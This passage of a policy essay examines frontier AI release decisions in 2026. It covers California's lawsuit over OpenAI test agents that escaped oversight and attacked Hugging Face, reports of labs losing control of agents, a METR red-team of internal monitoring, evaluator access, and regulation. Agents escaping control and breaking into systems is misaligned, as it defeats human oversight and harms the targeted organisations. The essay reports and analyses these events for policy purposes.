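The known record is too short to show that hurried releases are safe. It is also selective, because these cases became public when somebody complained or leaked a document. Nobody has counted the objections that turned out to be mistaken, which would include any prediction that Bard would cause a disaster.

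### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The agents involved ran on experimental models, so the case is about testing rather than a product launch. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI used unfair or deceptive business practices and that its testing is a public nuisance. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

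The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that:

- OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in an environment they could escape from, without proper oversight.
- It assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant watch, while it failed to follow its own internal policies.
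- It ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

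According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which KPBS reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, but nobody can say whether OpenAI's record is worse without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counts as losing control.

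OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He adds in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that since the attack OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

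Other companies' incidents are a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but not to the charge of deception, which depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true. OpenAI has weakened its defense against the deception charge by admitting that it wasn't monitoring the agents in ways its researchers considered important. The claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" will be harder to prove, because signs that look obvious in a complaint were scattered among several teams at the time. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

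California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order that it change its practices. An order requiring working monitors before a dangerous test would matter more than a small fine, because no federal law requires them.

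Bonta's office drew much of its evidence from reports that OpenAI published voluntarily, so other developers may decide it is safer to publish less about their own failures. Bonta has partly countered this by making OpenAI's alleged refusal to share details a separate complaint, but a company that never discovers or records its incidents would have no details to share.

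## How often expert concern has changed a release

No agreed figure exists for how often expert concern has changed a release. Adding up the known cases won't produce one, because most became known when a company announced its restraint or somebody complained. A fair count has to start from a list of models chosen without looking at what happened to them.

A simple way to list the releases to count is to include GPT-4 and every later model that set a new high on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Each was more capable than anything the public had used before, so the case for assessing its risks before release was especially strong. The rule also stops whoever is counting from picking convenient examples, although it leaves out some important decisions, such as updates to existing models.

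The counter would then put each model into one of five categories:

- Withheld: the developer decided not to release it.
- Delayed: it came out later than the developer had planned.
- Narrowed: fewer people got it, or they got it without some of its abilities.
- Given added safeguards: it came out for everyone, but with new protections.
- Unchanged.

Many cases are arguable, so two people should classify the models separately and compare their answers. The table shows a trial of the categories on fourteen decisions since GPT-4, including some about updates and products that Epoch's index wouldn't include.

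| Decision | Outcome | Role of concern | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Delayed | Contributed | The model needed more training anyway |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Unchanged | Little visible effect | A fixed launch date |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unchanged, then reversed | Outweighed | Good test scores |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Added safeguards | Probably decided it | Nothing obvious |
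| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Added safeguards | Probably decided it | Nothing obvious |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unchanged | Little visible effect | Most objections came after release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unchanged | Little visible effect | The outside tester didn't ask for a delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Narrowed | Probably decided it | A possible shortage of computing power |
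| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Added safeguards | Probably decided it | Nothing obvious |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Narrowed | Unclear | A government request |
| Muse, 2026 | Delayed | Contributed | The product may not have been ready |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Narrowed | Probably decided it | The Hugging Face attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Withheld | Probably decided it | Recent incidents, and an agent that customers might not trust |
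| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Narrowed | Unclear | Limited capacity, or a search for bugs |

Developers changed something in ten of the fourteen cases. The number falls to six if it includes only cases where expert concern probably decided the outcome, to three if added safeguards don't count, and to one if only withholding the model counts. The rate therefore ranges from 7 to 71 per cent, depending on which cases count.

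All five models that developers withheld or released more narrowly date from 2026. Expert concern may have gained influence that year, but the models also became more dangerous, and several incidents alarmed the companies. Both percentages leave out the many releases that nobody argued about, so neither estimates the true rate.

### What a public count misses

Shelved models don't get public scores, so they never enter the list. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified four unreleased Anthropic models during a review of the company in the autumn of 2026. Three had finished training between July and October, and one dated from 2022. The oldest may be the version of Claude that Anthropic held back in the summer of 2022, and the newer ones may still be released under other names.

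If concern had changed 6 of 26 released models, for example, the rate would be 23 per cent. If developers had also shelved four models out of concern, the rate would be 10 in 30, or 33 per cent. The total should also include models shelved for ordinary reasons, such as poor performance. If there were ten such models, the rate would be 10 in 40, or 25 per cent.

Unannounced fixes also make expert concern look less influential than it is. If a tester finds a fault in March and the team fixes it before a launch planned for May, outsiders see only a model that came out on time. If that had happened to five of the 20 released models that looked unchanged, concern would have affected 11 of the 26 models, or 42 per cent.

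Publicity can inflate the number of changes attributed to expert concern, because a company gains more from announcing that it held a model back for safety than from announcing that it ran short of chips. If two of the six known changes had other causes, the share of releases changed by expert concern would be 15 per cent.

Even an accurate count would be only a rough guide to future releases. With 6 changes among 26 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 11 to 42 per cent. The true uncertainty is greater, because a few companies make most of the models and each tends to treat its models similarly.

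Developers could remove much of the guesswork by giving an outside evaluator their plans for each model before safety testing begins, including the launch date, the intended users and the safeguards. The evaluator would then record every change to the plans, with its date and reason. If the record stayed private until after the launch, competitors would learn little from it.

### Concern, incidents and orders

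Expert concern changed a release if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner, more widely or with fewer protections. Nobody can directly observe what the developer would have done, but comparing similar models can help. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at about the time it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so a new law or a scandal affecting the whole company wouldn't explain the difference, but a shortage of computing power could if Astra needed more of it.

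Dates can rule out some explanations. A warning can't have caused a decision that the company had already made. If a company lifts a restriction as soon as new chips arrive, before it has solved the safety problem it cited, the restriction probably had more to do with a shortage of chips than with safety.

The influence of expert concern is harder to judge when a company acts after an incident. Experts had long warned that AI agents might escape human control, but OpenAI paused training only after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was the immediate cause, though the earlier warnings may have led the company to treat it as more than an ordinary software failure. A count of how often expert concern changed a release should put such cases in their own category. Government orders, like the one that took Fable 5 offline, should also be counted separately, because officials were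 worried but Anthropic had no choice.

The share of releases that changed is different from the share of warnings that worked. If experts objected to 8 of 26 releases and developers changed 6 of those, most warnings worked even though most releases went ahead as planned. If experts objected to all 26, the same six changes would mean that most warnings failed. Companies rarely publish internal objections, so nobody can currently calculate what share of warnings worked.

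### Scores for promises and openness

Researchers have instead measured what companies promise and disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from them, starting in 2023. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

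The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 scored zero. But a zero only means the team found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep some of their defences against theft secret.

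In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

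The findings about how much discretion companies keep matter most for releases. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and they don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. A framework this loose is unlikely to stop a release, because the company can interpret it to allow almost any decision. The scores are only for the documents, though, and a company may be stricter in practice. Some of the documents have also changed since they were scored. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its framework in February 2026.

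Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. More than a year after the summit, Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one, about three in five of those that had promised to.

AI companies seem to have become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

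Many established companies lost points, so the arrival of less open companies in the index can't explain all of the fall. But the team changed the indicators in 2025, so the averages for the two years aren't strictly comparable. Companies still tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks. Only some let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, an overlap that can inflate scores.

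These studies measure promises and disclosure, not release decisions. A company could ignore every objection or quietly shelve a dangerous model, regardless of how much it publishes. OpenAI ranked first for its White House commitments in a period that included the hurried tests of GPT-4o. The 2023 and 2024 editions of the transparency index did cover whether developers explain how they make release decisions, but a company can describe a good procedure without following it.

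### Evaluators inside the company

A warning is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't profit from the release. In late 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints it is "easy to do motivated reasoning". Companies can then persuade themselves to cut testing short to keep up with competitors.

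Embedded evaluators are meant to make that harder. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and similar access to internal systems to the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

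The access is narrower than "employee-level" suggests, since customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
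| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. CNA cites a Reuters report from the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

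These terms are much better than those of an ordinary pre-release test. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it had access to the model for 10 business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR received no payment for the work.

A separate METR project shows how much redactions can still matter. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

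Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that revealing what drives the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" and so increase the danger (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also said the project is separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before they arrived.

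McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical details, but it also protects the company, because critics may most need the same evidence that would most help competitors. One remedy would be to show the unredacted report to a government body or a second evaluator, who could check whether the conclusions follow from it.

Six people are also very few for a company of about 5,300. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell works for a security firm, so he may have an interest in more auditing. But a small team can find important faults. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, mention a METR employee who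 spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

METR can publish a warning but can't stop a launch. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR employee Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

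METR published both documents on 5 November. Four days later, Anthropic released its most powerful models so far. METR had not asked Anthropic to wait in its review. The published findings didn't cause the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, since Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus on 26 October. METR's staff were working inside the company by then, so they may have influenced the decision privately, and a public count would miss that influence.

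Such warnings would have more effect if a company had to answer them before its next launch. For example, if evaluators reported that a model had crossed a threshold, board members might have two weeks to accept the finding or sign a written explanation of why they disagreed. They could still decide to launch.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluations, according to UA.News. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the accord also includes internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

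The accord could have the same weakness as the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments were often vague and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "An outside auditor will review our models" is too vague because it doesn't specify which models or when. "An auditor we don't employ will report to the board at least 14 days before each frontier release" would be much easier to check.

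Even a vague promise can matter if customers, investors or courts take it seriously. A company that falsely tells the public that outside auditors review its models may face a claim for deception, like the one California has made about OpenAI's testing, though companies can avoid that risk by promising less.

### Which authorities can stop a model?

Most laws on frontier models require documents. Few let an authority keep a model from the public.

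| Law | What developers must do | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | No approval before release; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | No approval before release |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No approval before release, but the European Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
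| China's rules of August 2023 | Register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment | Approval before release |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the two American laws as centred on transparency. The laws have some force, because a developer whose framework forbids releasing a model above a certain threshold without particular safeguards would break the law by doing so. But a developer that writes only what it "may consider" doing has little to violate, so the laws also give companies a reason to avoid firm promises.

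California's fines are small for the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Under the EU AI Act, a company that refuses to restrict or withdraw a model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion.

European officials gained the power to enforce these rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. They can act only after they find a problem, which may be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download. Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Zhang and colleagues explain that the code requires a safety framework before a model goes on the market and gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical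 infrastructure.

Of the four, only China requires approval in advance. Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and are reasonably reliable. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules are mainly about content and security, so a model could pass and still help someone make a weapon. The rules show that a government can review models before release, though not whether it can recognise a catastrophic risk.

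Internal use gets less attention in most of these laws. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments. The European code calls for information on how a company has used a model in developing and testing AI. Neither specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report what their internal models can do, how long they work without supervision and how well safeguards have withstood attacks, and give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

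Governments can also apply laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5. That gives governments more power than the table shows, at least in the United States, but companies can't predict when or why officials will use it.

### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to impose limits on AI companies that these laws mostly don't. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems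 and from letting AI conduct or direct research into such systems on its own.

The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also cite AI executives' warnings as evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* gives the example of Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of a disastrous outcome.

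The nonprofits must first show that the companies have harmed them. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this claim has some chance. Persuading a judge to halt an industry because of a future catastrophe will be much harder, particularly when experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

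An order against "more capable" systems would also require the court to choose a test of capability and a limit. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, or slightly better at everything. Choosing would involve the same difficulties as Pachocki's proposal to limit perplexity. The order would also bind only the five defendants, so Chinese developers and American start-ups could continue.

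A narrower order seems more achievable. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A group of eight states wants courts to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values. Florida's request would require an overseer and a list of what the overseer may inspect, but no measure of capability. The judge hadn't ruled on it when the nonprofits sued.

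Congress may act before the courts do. Boston 25 News reports that Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, stress the need to regulate AI.

### Who should decide

The developer knows its model best and can act at once. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer loses revenue when it waits, and it controls most of the evidence others would need to challenge its decision. The nonprofits argue in their complaint that no other industry developing products this dangerous is allowed to regulate itself.

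Outside assessors don't lose sales when a launch is delayed, but CNA reports that experts worry about their independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An assessor that is too strict might not be invited back. An assessor such as METR can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but nobody has given it the right to decide how much risk the public should accept.

Governments have a better claim to that right, and they can bind every company in their territory at once, so a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar point in response to Florida, saying that governments have an important role in setting safety standards but that policies should apply to the whole industry. Critics mainly object that officials may lack the expertise and may act for political reasons, and the order against Fable 5 gave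 them grounds for both objections.

Giving several parties a veto would catch more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. If a developer would release 20 of every 100 dangerous models, and an assessor with a veto missed 30 per cent of those, 6 would get through. But if the developer and assessor each wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe models, together they would stop 19 per cent. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. An assessor that relies on the developer's own tests will tend to miss the same dangers, so its veto would add less protection.

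People who fear an irreversible disaster will accept many more blocked releases than people who think models mostly do good. Both groups might still agree that the developer should make the case for safety, outside assessors should check it, and a government agency should set the acceptable level of risk. Amodei's principles for legislation roughly follow this pattern.

The rule for what happens when the agency doesn't answer could then matter as much as its formal powers. An agency with too few experts will let almost everything through if companies may launch after 30 days without an answer, but it could hold up every frontier model in the country if they have to wait for one.
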